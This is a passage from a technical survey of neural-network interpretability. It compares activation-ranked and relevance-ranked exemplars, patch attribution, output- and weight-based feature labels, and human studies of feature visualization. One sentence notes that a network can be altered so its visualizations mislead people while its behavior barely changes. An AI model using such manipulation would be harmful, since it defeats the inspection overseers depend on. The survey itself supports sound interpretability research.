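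Suppose a channel has an activation of 10 on image P and 6 on image Q. On P, each unit of activation adds 0.1 to the score of the model's predicted class. On Q, each unit adds 0.5.

| Image | Activation | Effect per unit | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Q | 6 | 0.5 | 3 |

Suppose a channel fires more strongly on image P than on image Q, but barely affects the prediction on P and affects it more on Q. Ranking the images by relevance instead of activation would move Q ahead of P. A label written from images like P would describe inputs on which the channel fires strongly but has little effect on the prediction.

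### Passing relevance back through the network

The scores come from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which takes the score of one output, such as the class "dog", and divides it among the units of each earlier layer in turn. Suppose unit j adds up contributions z_ij = a_i w_ij from the units i below it, where a_i is a lower unit's activation and w_ij is the weight on its connection to j. If z_j is the sum of those contributions and R_j is the relevance that unit j has already received, the lower unit i receives

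R_i = Σⱼ (z_ij / z_j) R_j

A unit that supplied 30% of the sum gets 30% of the relevance. In this basic form, the total relevance stays the same from layer to layer.

*Concept relevance propagation* (CRP) adds a filter to the backward pass, setting relevance to zero for every unit outside a chosen set θ. If θ contains the class "dog" and a channel for fur, the heat map shows where fur supported the classification as a dog.

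To choose exemplars for a channel, the researchers compute its relevance on every image x in the probing dataset and, as with activations, take either the sum or the maximum over its positions i:

T_sum(x) = Σᵢ Rᵢ(x | θ)

T_max(x) = maxᵢ Rᵢ(x | θ)

They then rank the images by one of these numbers instead of by activation.

### When the two rankings agree

Relevance makes no difference if the feature feeds the output directly through a fixed positive weight. Let the output be y = wa + r, where a is the feature's activation, w is its weight and r is the contribution of everything else. LRP starts with relevance y at the output and gives the feature its share:

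(wa / y) · y = wa

Multiplying all the activations by the same positive number doesn't change their order, so the two rankings are identical. P and Q could not both occur in such a network, because the effect per unit would be w on every image.

Rankings by activation and by relevance can differ if there are nonlinear layers between the feature and the output. Suppose the next unit computes max(0, x₁ − x₂), where x₁ is the feature of interest and x₂ is another feature. If x₁ is 10 and x₂ is 12 for one image, the unit outputs zero and x₁ gets no relevance. If x₁ is 6 and x₂ is 2 for a second image, the unit outputs 4. When all of that output counts as relevance, x₁ gets (6/4) × 4 = 6 and x₂ gets −2, so the second image ranks first by relevance even though its x₁ activation is weaker.

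The choice of class can also make the relevance ranking differ from the activation ranking, even in a linear layer, because a feature has a different weight for each class. If a feature's weight for a class is negative, the images that activate it most strongly have the lowest relevance for that class. Achtibat and colleagues found several channels in the image classifier VGG-16 that all activate on buttons and seemed nearly redundant when judged by activation alone. In a picture of a remote control, two channels for round buttons had positive relevance for the class "remote control", and a channel for keyboard layouts had negative relevance. In a picture of a laptop, the signs were almost the opposite for the class "laptop".

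A channel therefore has a separate exemplar set for each class. Researchers can compute relevance for the correct class, the predicted class or any other, and they don't need labeled images to do so. For one VGG-16 channel, the images with the highest relevance overall show many kinds of objects. The three classes that rely on the channel most are "strawberry", "ambulance" and "hen", and their exemplars contain red berries, red stripes and the red skin on a hen's head. An explainer given only the strawberry set might label the channel "strawberries", but color is the obvious link between all three sets.

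### Comparisons with activation ranking

Activation and relevance are often only loosely related. In a middle layer of a ResNet, the researchers found a correlation of only 0.11 between the average activation and average relevance of the neurons in one channel. For a single neuron with strong activations, the correlation across images was 0.55. The following cases show how much examples chosen by relevance can differ from those chosen by activation.

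| Channel | Highest activation | Highest relevance |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, channel 350 | Brightly colored cars, bananas, artichokes | Alligators, crocodiles, limousines, mostly gray |
| VGG-16 variant, channel 361 | Spider webs, whiskers | Written characters |
| Bird classifier, channel 55 | Green areas | Yellow areas |
| VGG-16, channel 323 | Sea scenes by sum, long-furred dog legs by maximum | Sea scenes by either rule |
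| VGG-16, channel 126 | Round orange shapes by sum, bow ties and neckties by maximum | Bow ties and neckties by either rule |

Channel 350 seems to detect a coarse pattern that occurs on both artichokes and reptile scales. It was the second most relevant channel in its layer for the top alligator image, with 5.1% of the total relevance (counting negative values as positive). For the ambulance image that activated it most strongly, it ranked 27th, with 0.8%.

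The researchers found a flaw in the training data by examining channel 361. Many ImageNet photographs of safes, whistles, mops and can openers carry a faint watermark, and the network had learned to use the lettering as evidence for those classes. Labeling the channel "thin white lines" would not have revealed this. However, the network also uses the channel legitimately to recognize pumas by their whiskers, and it could still recognize the safe from other features after the researchers switched off the 20 channels most relevant to the watermark.

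Channel 55 is in the first layer, so its weights apply directly to the image's colors and provide an independent check on the label "green." The weights favor green and suppress blue, the opposite of yellow. Adding red to a green patch makes it yellow and barely reduces the activation. The label is therefore correct but incomplete, and the examples chosen by relevance showed that the channel also responds to yellow.

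Ranking images by maximum activation failed for channel 323, and ranking by summed activation failed for channel 126. Researchers can't know in advance which will work for a given feature. Across VGG-16, the top images by sum and by maximum overlapped more under relevance than under activation. The relevance and activation sets had an average overlap below 0.3, even when both used the sum. Overlap is an imperfect measure in the early layers because, if nearly every photograph contains red stripes, two rankings can have different top photographs that show the same thing. Agreement between two relevance rankings also doesn't prove that their examples are representative.

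The researchers acknowledge that it is hard to measure which set explains a channel better. They ran a user study in which they assigned 25 participants to each of five explanation methods and asked them to judge whether a black border had influenced an image classifier. Participants who saw CRP heat maps with relevance-ranked examples recognized the border's influence in 89% of the cases where it existed, and correctly ruled it out in 73% of the others. For the next best method, a heat map called Grad-CAM, the figures were 75% and 53%. No group saw CRP heat maps with activation-ranked examples, so the improvement could come from the heat maps, from having examples at all or from the way the researchers ranked them. Participants also rated the CRP explanations the least clear of the five.

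Researchers can use relevance without ranking examples by it. In *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), several of whom had earlier helped develop Relevance Maximization, choose examples by activation and use CRP to crop each image to the part that mattered. They then compute relevance separately for individual predictions. This keeps evidence about what activates a neuron apart from evidence about how the model uses it.

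### Which part of an exemplar caused the activation

Relevance Maximization starts at the output and measures how much a feature's activation contributed to it. To crop an example to the part that caused the activation, researchers instead start at the feature and trace back to the input.

People often guess wrongly which part of an example activates a feature. Achtibat and colleagues show a channel whose example images include a bird with a bright red spot on its head and a drill throwing a blue spark. But heat maps showed that the channel responded to stripes on the bird's breast and to hair-like sparks beside the drill. The researchers admit in a footnote that the bright details had distracted them too.

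In a vision transformer, the location of an activation can be misleading. These models divide an image into patches, and attention layers copy information between them, so a feature can fire at one patch because of something in another. In *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, Han, Kim and Kwak (2025) describe an SAE feature that they call "Despair". In one image, it fires most strongly on a patch of empty floor because of spilled pills and a frowning face elsewhere in the image, and it fires only when both are present. An explainer that saw only the floor patch would see nothing that shows why the feature fired.

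Causal Feature Explanation (CaFE) scores every patch of an image by its contribution to a feature's activation, using a version of layer-wise relevance propagation adapted to attention layers. The researchers applied it to sparse autoencoders trained on the activations of CLIP, a model that relates images to text. For one feature, the strongest activations suggested an open mouth, but CaFE showed that the feature also needed eyes and a nose, as in a roaring face.

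Han and colleagues tested the scores by starting from a blank image and adding patches from the original in order of importance. If the order is good, the feature's activation should recover after a few patches. Ordering patches by CaFE scores restored the activation much faster than ordering them by where the feature fired. The LRP-based scores also did better than scores from three other attribution methods. CaFE helped modestly even for features that fire on the patches that cause their activation.

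The insertion test shows that the chosen patches are enough to activate the feature, but not that all of them are necessary. A few patches on a blank background are also unlike the model's usual inputs. Han and colleagues inspected the first 100 features in each layer by hand to see how often the strongest activations were in a different place from their cause. This mismatch was rare before layer 9 and peaked at about 14% at layer 22, so highlighting the active patch usually doesn't mislead the explainer about location. The exceptions were often abstract or composite features, such as "three" or "knight in armour".

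Language models have the same problem, because a feature can fire on one token because of an earlier one. In *Circuit Insights*, Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025) address it with a method called CircuitLens. They work with transcoders, relatives of SAEs that approximate what a layer computes instead of reconstructing its activations. If a feature fires at token t, the contribution of an earlier token s through one attention head is

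α_ts × (**W** **r**_s · **e**)

where α_ts is the attention from t to s, **r**_s is the model's vector at s, **W** is the head's transformation of that vector, and **e** is the direction that the feature detects. The researchers keep the tokens with unusually large contributions and hide most of the rest from the explainer. One feature in Gemma 2 2B fired on words with no obvious connection. The tokens that contributed to those activations included "the", "this", "former" and "latter", which suggested that the feature responds to things the text has already mentioned.

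This could help when the cause of a closing quotation mark is two paragraphs earlier, provided the excerpt still includes that passage. On standard tests, CircuitLens gave far fewer features extremely unclear labels than activation-based methods did, but its labels still depended on the dataset.

### Labels drawn from outputs

Some methods give the explainer no examples, only the words that a feature makes more or less likely. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) compares two such methods against labeling from top examples.

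*Vocabulary projection* computes a score for every token in the vocabulary directly from the model's weights:

**s** = **W**_U LayerNorm(**v**)

Here **v** is the direction that the feature adds to the model's internal vector, LayerNorm is the model's final rescaling step, and **W**_U is the matrix that turns the internal vector into token scores. The explainer reads the 50 tokens with the highest scores and the 50 with the lowest. *Token change* produces a similar list by experiment. The researchers run 32 short random prompts through the model, fix the feature at a high activation, run the prompts again and average the change in each token's score. The explainer gets the 20 tokens that rose most and the 20 that fell most.

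The researchers tested every label against both the feature's inputs and its effect on outputs:

- **Input test.** Gemini 1.5 Pro read the label and wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. A label passed if the first five had a higher average activation.
- **Output test.** The model continued prompts such as "I think" with the feature turned up, and then with each of two random features turned up instead. GPT-4o mini had to pick the set of continuations that matched the label, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

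For SAE features in the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B, labels from top examples passed the output test 49% of the time, compared with 57% for vocabulary projection and 55% for token change. Labels from top examples usually did better than the other two on the input test. For neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, for example, they passed it 86% of the time, compared with 71% for vocabulary projection and 74% for token change.

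Combining both kinds of evidence usually worked best. For the Gemma features, labels from top examples alone passed the input test about 57% of the time, and adding projected tokens raised the rate to 67%. The projected tokens may have helped the explainer choose among the several labels that fit a small set of examples. The input test is lenient, however, because any difference in the right direction is enough to pass.

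Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared labels from top examples with labels from vocabulary projection for 100 SAE features, using only labels that passed both tests. The two labels were similar in 41% of cases. In 23%, the projected label was a broader version of the top-example label, and in 13% the two had no clear relation. In the remaining 23%, the labels described different aspects that made sense together. For example, one feature activates in sentences about business competition and promotes the word "war". Together, its two labels would lead a reader to expect "trade war" or "bidding war", which neither would do alone.

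Output evidence can also help with features that have no activating examples. The researchers took 1,850 SAE features that never activated on Neuronpedia's dataset and built test prompts from the words each one promoted or suppressed. These prompts activated 62% of the residual-stream features and 9% of those in another part of the network. Most of the successful prompts contained a single word after the start-of-text marker. Many "dead" features can therefore fire, but a lone word at the start of a text may not resemble the inputs that activate them in ordinary use.

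### Labels from weights alone

Vocabulary projection needs no dataset, but it still needs an explainer to turn the tokens into a label. WeightLens, the other method that Golimblevskaia and colleagues introduced, needs neither. It finds tokens with unusually strong connections to a transcoder feature, either directly or through features in earlier layers. It then runs these tokens through the model and keeps only those that activate the feature. A program merges different forms of the same word, and the resulting list is the label.

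The method produced confirmed labels for 59% of features in GPT-2 Small, 33% in Gemma 2 2B and 25% in Llama 3.2 1B. These labels matched or beat activation-based ones at helping another model write text that activates the feature. They did worse on a test of whether the feature fires mainly on the concept described, because each label is a list of words and can't show that a word activates the feature only in certain contexts. Features without a confirmed label were also hard to label from exemplars.

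Weights show a feature's effect on output words only if that effect is fairly direct. Liu and Deng found that almost no features in the first layers of Llama 3.1 8B promoted a coherent set of words, compared with more than half in the last layer. When they used the weights to check which input words the early features responded to, they found that many had a clear subject, which vocabulary projection alone would have missed.

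Some features act mainly by changing which tokens the model attends to. In another experiment, Liu and Deng used the weights to find features that should strongly affect the next layer's attention. Removing one of them typically changed that attention at least 43 times as much as removing a comparable feature. The effect depends on what else is in the text, so a list of promoted words can't describe it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues likewise warn that their methods may fail for features that are hard to express in words, such as those for position.

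### How often inputs and outputs differ

In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often a feature's input meaning differs from its output meaning. They built an AI agent, DAFI, that writes a label for each meaning and a statement linking the two, then revises all three for up to ten rounds. DAFI can collect its own evidence by running short texts through the model. They tested it on 250 SAE features from five layers of Gemma 2 2B.

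They compared the meanings only when both labels were reliable. An input label had to predict at least 80% of the texts that should activate the feature and at least 80% of similar texts that should not. An output label had to account for most of the increase in token scores when the researchers changed the feature's activation, with a penalty for wrongly including tokens whose scores fell. Both labels passed for 215 features, which fell into three groups:

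| Relation | Share | Activates on | Promotes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent | 29.3% | Construction materials | "mortar", "limestone", "blocks" |
| Shift | 63.7% | Tourism | "Malibu", "Kauai", "Puglia" |
| Break | 7.0% | "progress" and related words | "whilst", "enquiry" |

In a *shift*, the two meanings differ but have an understandable connection. In a *break*, the researchers found no connection. Shifts and breaks together make up 70.7% of the features, so the input label alone would not describe most features' effect on the output.

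Much of this is to be expected from a model trained to predict the next word, because a model that always promoted the subject of the preceding text would make poor predictions. For example, text about eligibility for a program often goes on to explain how to apply, and one of the features activates on eligibility and promotes "apply" and "file".

The percentage depends on how finely one divides meanings. The researchers count a feature that activates on trucks and promotes "freight" and "loading" as a shift, but one that activates on construction materials and promotes "mortar" as equivalent. They classified the pairs with help from a language model and reviewed the results themselves. Two researchers rated 40 of DAFI's linking statements without seeing its scores, and their ratings largely agreed with those scores. This did not test the classification into three groups. Gur-Arieh and colleagues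 called 41% of their pairs similar, in a smaller sample with different categories. Both studies found that the two labels usually differ, though often in a sensible way.

The difference matters most for *steering*, which means changing a feature's activation to control what a model writes. Liu and colleagues used DAFI's labels to choose which of 500 features were suitable for steering toward a given concept. The chosen features scored 23% higher than the unfiltered set, averaged over stricter and looser selections. Someone who wanted a model to write about tourism in general might choose the tourism feature by its input label and get a list of destinations instead.

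### Limits of relevance

A relevance score depends on the attribution method. Suppose a feature's contribution to the output equals its activation up to 4 and stays at 4 above that. At an activation of 10, a method that measures the effect of a tiny change gives the feature no relevance, but switching the feature off would reduce the output by 4. The starting value in LRP can also matter. If it is 1 instead of the class score, relevance becomes a share of the output. Even in the linear case, an activation that contributes 6 to a score of 20 then ranks above one that contributes 10 to a score of 100.

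Basic LRP can also miss a feature's effect when the feature suppresses a later unit. In the earlier example, the next unit computed max(0, x₁ − x₂), and its output was zero when x₁ was 10 and x₂ was 12. LRP gives neither feature any relevance there. That is reasonable for x₁, since removing it would change nothing, but removing x₂ would raise the output from 0 to 10. If exemplars for x₂ came only from images where it had high relevance, they would leave out the images where x₂ kept the unit's output at zero.

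Attribution is sometimes accurate for real models. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) compares two SAE features on the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", one selected by attribution and the other by a different statistical score. Changing the first raised the probability of "Turkish" from 0.349 to 0.403, close to the effect attribution predicted. Changing the second by four times as much raised it only to 0.353. The example was chosen afterward as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often attribution is this accurate.

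Predictions are less reliable when the effect passes through another SAE. The standard calculation assumes that the same later features stay active when an earlier feature changes. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) tests this on five pairs of public SAEs that keep a fixed number of features active for each token. Removing one earlier feature changed which later features were active in 74% to 89% of cases, and the features that switched on or off accounted for most of the total change. In a pair without a fixed number, features also switched often, but the switches accounted for only about 5% of the change.

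Researchers must also choose which output to explain. An image classifier has a fixed list of classes, but a language model outputs one of tens of thousands of tokens at every step, and a feature may affect a word much later in the text. Golimblevskaia and colleagues generated 15 tokens after each activation to look for delayed effects, and each token required another forward and backward pass through the model. Most of the influence they found was on the first token, but one feature in a late layer helped produce whole phrases such as "on the basis of". An explainer given only the next token would miss part of that effect.

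Relevance ranking still depends on the probing dataset. Achtibat and colleagues examined a network trained to classify birds. The exemplars for one channel were all whole birds with several features in common, so it was hard to tell which feature mattered. After they added ImageNet photographs, they could identify the channel as a detector of small dots.

Relevance ranking also tends to leave out inputs that activate a feature without affecting the chosen output. This helps when explaining a prediction, but not when using the feature as a detector that raises an alarm whenever its activation is high. An engineer might use channel 350 to detect reptiles because its most relevant images show alligators and crocodiles, but bananas and artichokes would set off the alarm too.

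## Synthesized images compared with natural ones

Researchers who rank images by relevance or by activation can only pick from images that someone has already collected. *Feature visualization* creates a new image for the feature instead. The aim is to find the image x\* that activates the feature most:

x\* = argmax_x f(x)

Nobody can check every possible image, and the activation may have many separate peaks, so researchers look for one of the peaks. They start from random noise and compute how a small change to each pixel would change the activation. They then adjust all the pixels at once, as *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) describes:

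x ← x + η ∂f/∂x

The number η sets the size of the step, and the researchers repeat the step until they reach a limit they have chosen.

Suppose an image has three pixels and the feature computes f(x) = 2x₁ − x₂. The derivatives are 2, −1 and 0. If every pixel starts at 0.5, one step with η = 0.1 changes them to 0.7, 0.4 and 0.5, and the activation rises from 0.5 to 1.0. The third pixel never changes, because it has no effect on the feature. In photographs, however, the third pixel might be bright whenever the first is, so an explainer could easily mistake it for part of what the feature detects.

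The main appeal of synthesized images is that they can isolate what activates a feature. Photographs of dogs' eyes nearly always include dogs' faces, so top-activating photographs may not show which of the two a feature needs. A synthesized image could contain eyes without a face.

### Keeping the images recognizable

In a real network, this procedure tends to produce noisy patterns that activate the feature strongly but mean nothing to a person. Researchers therefore add a regularizer R, which penalizes unrealistic images, and a number λ that sets the strength of the penalty:

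x\* = argmax_x [f(x) − λR(x)]

*Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (Fel, Boissin and colleagues, 2023) reviews the main ways to keep synthesized images realistic. Some methods suppress fine detail, for example by blurring the image at each step, but this can remove real edges. Others require the activation to stay high when the image shifts or rotates slightly. A third approach searches only among the outputs of an image generator trained on photographs. The results are realistic, but nobody can tell which parts of the image reflect the network under study and which come from the generator.

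MACO, a method for synthesizing images, treats an image as a sum of waves, each with a magnitude (its strength) and a phase (its position). People recognize objects mainly by phase. MACO therefore fixes the magnitudes at their average over natural photographs and adjusts only the phases.

These constraints affect what the final image contains. In one vision transformer, MACO's images scored an average of 5.12 for their target classes. When Fel and colleagues removed the method's random cropping, its added noise and a mask that hides unimportant areas, the score rose to 11.7, but the images became less like natural photographs. The regularizer, rather than the effort to raise the activation, therefore accounts for some of what a viewer sees in a regularized image.

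### Searching without gradients

Researchers need a network's weights to compute the derivatives, and they can't get the equivalent from a living brain. *Gradient-Free Activation Maximization for Identifying Effective Stimuli* (Xiao and Kreiman, 2019) describes XDream, a method that needs only the activations. A genetic algorithm proposes 20 codes, and an image generator turns each code into an image. The algorithm then uses the activations to propose the next 20 codes. A typical run lasts 500 rounds and tests 10,000 images.

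Xiao and Kreiman tested XDream on artificial networks. For one unit, it produced an image with an activation of 72.42, while the highest activation from more than 1.4 million ImageNet photographs was 40.55. Different random starting codes produced images with different pixels but similar colors and shapes. For a unit that detects loudspeakers, the image had loudspeaker-like features but did not show a realistic object.

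*Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) reports a similar result for a model that predicts brain activity. An optimized image raised the predicted response of a face-selective brain area about four times as much as a portrait photograph did. The comparison used only one portrait, and the strong response doesn't mean the model treats the image as an ordinary face.

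The objection that extreme inputs may not resemble typical ones is even stronger for synthesized images than for top-activating photographs. A synthesized image that activates a feature more than any photograph does may show little about how the feature responds to photographs.

### Predicting which photograph activates a feature

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann et al., 2020) tested whether synthesized images help people predict a feature's behavior. It used channels from the image classifier InceptionV1 and synthesized the images with the method from *Feature Visualization* (2017).

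In each trial, participants saw two photographs and had to pick the one that activated a channel strongly. The other activated it very weakly. Except in a control condition, the screen also showed nine reference images with very high activations and nine with very low ones. These were either all synthesized or all photographs. Participants rated their confidence and learned the right answer after each trial.

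The first experiment tested ten participants, all familiar with networks of this kind, on 45 channels. They chose correctly in 82 ± 4% of trials with synthesized references and 92 ± 2% with photographs (margins are two standard errors). Without references, they were close to the 50% expected from guessing. When they chose correctly, they were about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs and more often very confident.

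A second experiment, with ten experts and thirteen lay participants, varied the number and kind of references:

| Experiment | References shown | Synthesized | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Nine strongest, nine weakest | 82 ± 4% | 92 ± 2% |
| Second | Nine strongest, nine weakest | 72 ± 4% | 91 ± 3% |
| Second | One strongest | 64 ± 5% | 73 ± 4% |

Photographs were more helpful in every version. Experts did no better than lay participants, so unfamiliarity with synthesized images probably doesn't explain the result. Photographs were more helpful even for some channels in the first experiment that were hand-picked for their clear visualizations. The size of the advantage is less certain. With the same number and kind of references, it was 10 points in the first experiment and 19 in the second, which used a different sample of channels.

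Participants chose between photographs that were extreme cases. When there were nine references of each kind, the strongly activating photograph came from ranks 91 to 110 out of 50,000, and the weakly activating one was among the 20 lowest. A participant who noticed only that yellow images activate a channel could do well without knowing whether it responds to bananas, taxis or anything yellow. The experiment therefore did not test whether either kind of reference helps people predict moderate activations or distinguish two photographs with similar activations. Borowski and colleagues acknowledge this limit and say they designed the task to get the best possible performance.

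The task may also favor photographs. If a channel detects dogs' snouts and its top photographs all show dogs on grass, a participant could choose correctly by matching the grass. A synthesized image without grass would show more accurately what activates the channel, but it would give the participant one less clue. Borowski and colleagues reply that the purpose of an explanation is to predict how a network handles natural images. That justifies testing on photographs, but if participants can choose correctly by matching the grass, the test can't show whether they have identified what activates the channel.

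### More models and a better baseline

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, extended the experiment to nine models and collected more than 130,000 responses from over 1,900 people. Photographs remained more helpful than synthesized images. One of the models was a ResNet-50 trained to resist tiny pixel changes designed to fool it. Researchers had hoped that such training would give clearer visualizations, and participants did better with this model's synthesized images than with those of the ordinary ResNet-50, but photographs were still far more helpful. Scores fell sharply when the researchers made the task harder by using less extreme photographs.

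Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, found that people can partly solve this kind of task by elimination. They replaced the strongest reference photographs with ones ranked 25,000th out of 50,000, which reveal almost nothing about what activates the feature. Participants still chose correctly 60.0% of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer, because they could see from the weakest references what the feature does not respond to.

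Elimination may have increased the advantage of photographs in the earlier studies, since a weakly activating photograph probably resembles other weak photographs more than it resembles a synthesized image. But it can't explain the whole advantage, because in Borowski and colleagues' second experiment, photographs were still more helpful when participants saw only a single strong reference and no weak ones.

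Colin and colleagues asked participants either to click on the part of a new photograph where they expected the feature to fire or to describe the feature in words, rather than to choose between two photographs. Everyone saw a synthesized image together with nine top photographs and their heat maps, so the study doesn't show which kind of image helped more.

The results suggest that confidence is a poor guide to understanding. Participants were most confident when they described features from the vision model DINOv2, but those features had the lowest score on the clicking task, at 71. Features from a model of similar size trained on labeled images scored 86, and chance was 50.

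### Covering part of a photograph

A better test of whether people understand what activates a channel would keep the rest of the scene the same. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021), Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues made two copies of a strongly activating photograph and covered a different square in each. One square was placed where it reduced the activation most, and the other where it left the activation highest. Participants had to pick the copy with the higher activation. If both copies still show the same background, such as grass, matching it no longer helps. Someone who knows that a channel responds to a dog's eye, and not to its whole head, should be able to tell which square matters more.

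The researchers compared five conditions, with 50 crowdworkers in each:

- **Synthesized images.** Participants saw nine images made by the 2017 method.
- **Photographs.** They saw nine photographs with very high activations.
- **A mixture.** They saw five photographs and four synthesized images.
- **Blurred photographs.** Everything was out of focus except the patch that mattered most.
- **No references.** They had only the two copies to go on.

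Accuracy was about 67% with synthesized images, between 66% and 67% in the other conditions with references, and 60% without references. Two of the researchers did the task and scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the crowdworkers. Always choosing the copy that hides less of the main object gave 63% without any references.

The large advantage of photographs disappeared, which fits the idea that it came partly from matching whole scenes. But synthesized images showed no clear advantage either, although this task tested what they were supposed to provide. The margins of error were three to five points, so a small difference could have gone undetected. A square of fixed size may also cover more than the feature responds to, which would make the task too coarse to show whether people knew precisely what caused the response.

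### Do newer visualizations help more?

In 2023, Fel and colleagues reused the covered-patch design to evaluate MACO. They recruited 191 people, excluded 17 who scored significantly below chance, and analyzed the answers of the remaining 174. Each participant saw synthesized images from the 2017 method, MACO images with or without the mask, or no references. The 57 trials covered 19 classes in each of three networks.

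MACO's images helped participants significantly more than the older method's, which were not significantly better than no images. Without the mask, MACO's images multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 2.5 compared with no images. Someone who would otherwise be right 60% of the time would be right about 79% of the time.

This does not overturn the earlier findings, because no one in the study saw reference photographs. The task also differed, because Fel and colleagues tested only units in the output layer, each of which stands for a class such as "peacock" or "mushroom". A participant who recognized the class could often work out which square mattered, whereas a channel in the middle of a network may respond to something with no familiar name.

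For the main study, the researchers also moved the second square onto another object or a different part of the same object. In a pilot study, it had often covered only background, so participants without references were right 83% of the time.

*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) adjusts an image until its activations in several layers have a similar distribution to those produced by a set of real images, instead of maximizing one activation. For a neuron inside the network, the real images are the patches that activate it most strongly. The method also gives more weight to activations that are relevant to the neuron, so that grass behind a bird's beak has less influence.

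In a covered-patch study with 42 people and nine inner neurons, participants were right 95% of the time with VITAL, 89% with MACO and 87% with the 2017 method. The study did not include a condition with photographs or one without references. The high scores for all three methods may mean the images helped or the task was easy, as in Fel and colleagues' pilot.

VITAL also loses some of the independence from a dataset that made synthesis attractive. Görgün and colleagues tested this by adding 20 images from other classes to the reference sets for a group of output units. A separate vision model recognized the intended class in 67% of the original visualizations but only 47% of the new ones. For a neuron inside the network, top-activating patches from a narrow dataset could make VITAL's images misleading, much as they mislead an explainer, although the relevance weights may help.

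Synthesized images sometimes activate a feature less than photographs do. Görgün and colleagues compared images synthesized for 90 inner neurons of ResNet-50 with the 50 photographs that activated each neuron most. In random pairings, the synthesized image had the higher activation 31% of the time for the 2017 method, 26% for MACO and 56% for VITAL. Constraints that make an image easier to recognize can therefore keep it from maximizing the feature's activation.

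### Different paths through the network

The human studies measure what people can learn from synthesized images. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) instead examined how a network processes them. If a visualization of the "cat" unit shows what the network uses to recognize cats, it should activate roughly the same earlier units as a photograph of a cat.

They tested this on the output units of InceptionV1, because each of these has a known meaning. For every layer, they computed the rank correlation between the activations from two images. They did this for pairs of photographs from the same class, pairs from different classes, and pairs of a photograph and a visualization of its class. If the average correlations are s_same, s_diff and s_vis, the normalized similarity is

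(s_vis − s_diff) / (s_same − s_diff)

A visualization scores 1 if it resembles photographs of its class as much as they resemble each other, and 0 if it resembles them no more than photographs of another class do. If the average correlation is 0.50 between photographs of the same class, 0.30 between photographs of different classes, and 0.32 between the visualization and photographs of its class, the score is (0.32 − 0.30)/(0.50 − 0.30), or 0.1.

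The similarity was close to zero through the first two thirds of the layers and rose in the last third. In the first two thirds, a photograph of a cat had about as much in common with a picture of a pizza as with a visualization of "cat". Differences in the earliest layers might be harmless, since a useful drawing of a cat doesn't need a photograph's colors or textures. But some of the later layers with low similarity detect complex patterns and parts of objects, which a good visualization should share with real cats.

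Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualizations don't explain how networks process natural images. The evidence supports this for the route images take through the network, at least for the 2017 method and this one model. But participants in the first experiment by Borowski and colleagues used the visualizations to predict activations with 82% accuracy, so the images do carry some information about what a feature detects. Passing the check also wouldn't prove that a method is reliable. VITAL, for example, directly matches activations in several layers to those from real images, so it should do well partly by design.

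Someone with access to a network can also alter it so that its visualizations mislead people while its behavior on ordinary images hardly changes.

### What a maximum can establish

Geirhos and colleagues also asked how much a perfect visualization could reveal. Suppose a researcher knows the image with the highest activation, the image with the lowest, and both activations, f_max and f_min. The researcher wants to predict f(x) for a new image x. Guessing the midpoint, (f_max + f_min)/2, can never be wrong by more than half the range:

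|f(x) − (f_max + f_min)/2| ≤ (f_max − f_min)/2

They proved that no method of prediction can guarantee a smaller error, even if the researcher knows the function is a neural network. For any feature, another function of the same type can have the same visualizations but respond very differently to other images. The researcher can't even be sure whether f(x) is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

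An example with two pixels, each between 0 and 1, shows why. Consider two features:

f(x) = 0.9x₁ + 0.1x₂

g(x) = 0.1x₁ + 0.9x₂

The functions f and g both have their maximum of 1 when both pixels are white and their minimum of 0 when both are black, so their visualizations are identical. If only the first pixel is white, f is 0.9 and g is 0.1. The visualization correctly shows that both pixels raise the activation, but not which one matters more. Someone trying to separate the contributions of a dog's eye and its face could have the same problem, because both may appear in the synthesized image even if one contributes very little.

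Prediction is reliable only under strong assumptions. If the feature is linear and has a single input, its activations at the two endpoints determine every activation in between. If the researcher knows that the activation changes slowly enough between images, an image close to the one that maximizes it must also have a high activation. Real image features have thousands of inputs, and researchers rarely know in advance how quickly the activation can change.

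These results concern what visualizations can guarantee, so they don't show that visualizations usually mislead. They also give no reason to prefer photographs, since a feature's activations on nine photographs don't determine its activation on a tenth. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualization to explore what a unit might detect, not to confirm it, and always combining it with other evidence, such as dataset examples.

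## Near misses and inputs made to test a label

Dataset examples can't supply everything a visualization leaves out, because researchers usually choose them for their high activations too. If all the inputs activate the feature, the explainer can't tell which of their shared properties are necessary for activation. As the example of "stop" after "don't" showed, activating inputs can refute a label that is too narrow but not one that is too broad. Even to refute a narrow label, the sample must include an activating input that the label doesn't cover.

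Activating examples can also hide an exception. In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had three interpretability experts check automatically written labels for 16,384 SAE features in Gemma 2 9B. One expert noticed that feature 13143 fired on words beginning with "sta", such as "station", "static" and "Stanford", while feature 13256 fired only on "state". Feature 13143 seemed to respond to every "sta" word except "state".

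The label "words beginning with *sta*" would fit every exemplar of feature 13143, but a reader would then expect the feature to respond to "state". Someone reading a list of activating words is unlikely to notice that "state" is missing. The expert noticed because DECODE, Kim and colleagues' system, pairs SAE features with similar directions and shows their examples side by side. The exemplars of feature 13256 therefore served as near misses for feature 13143.

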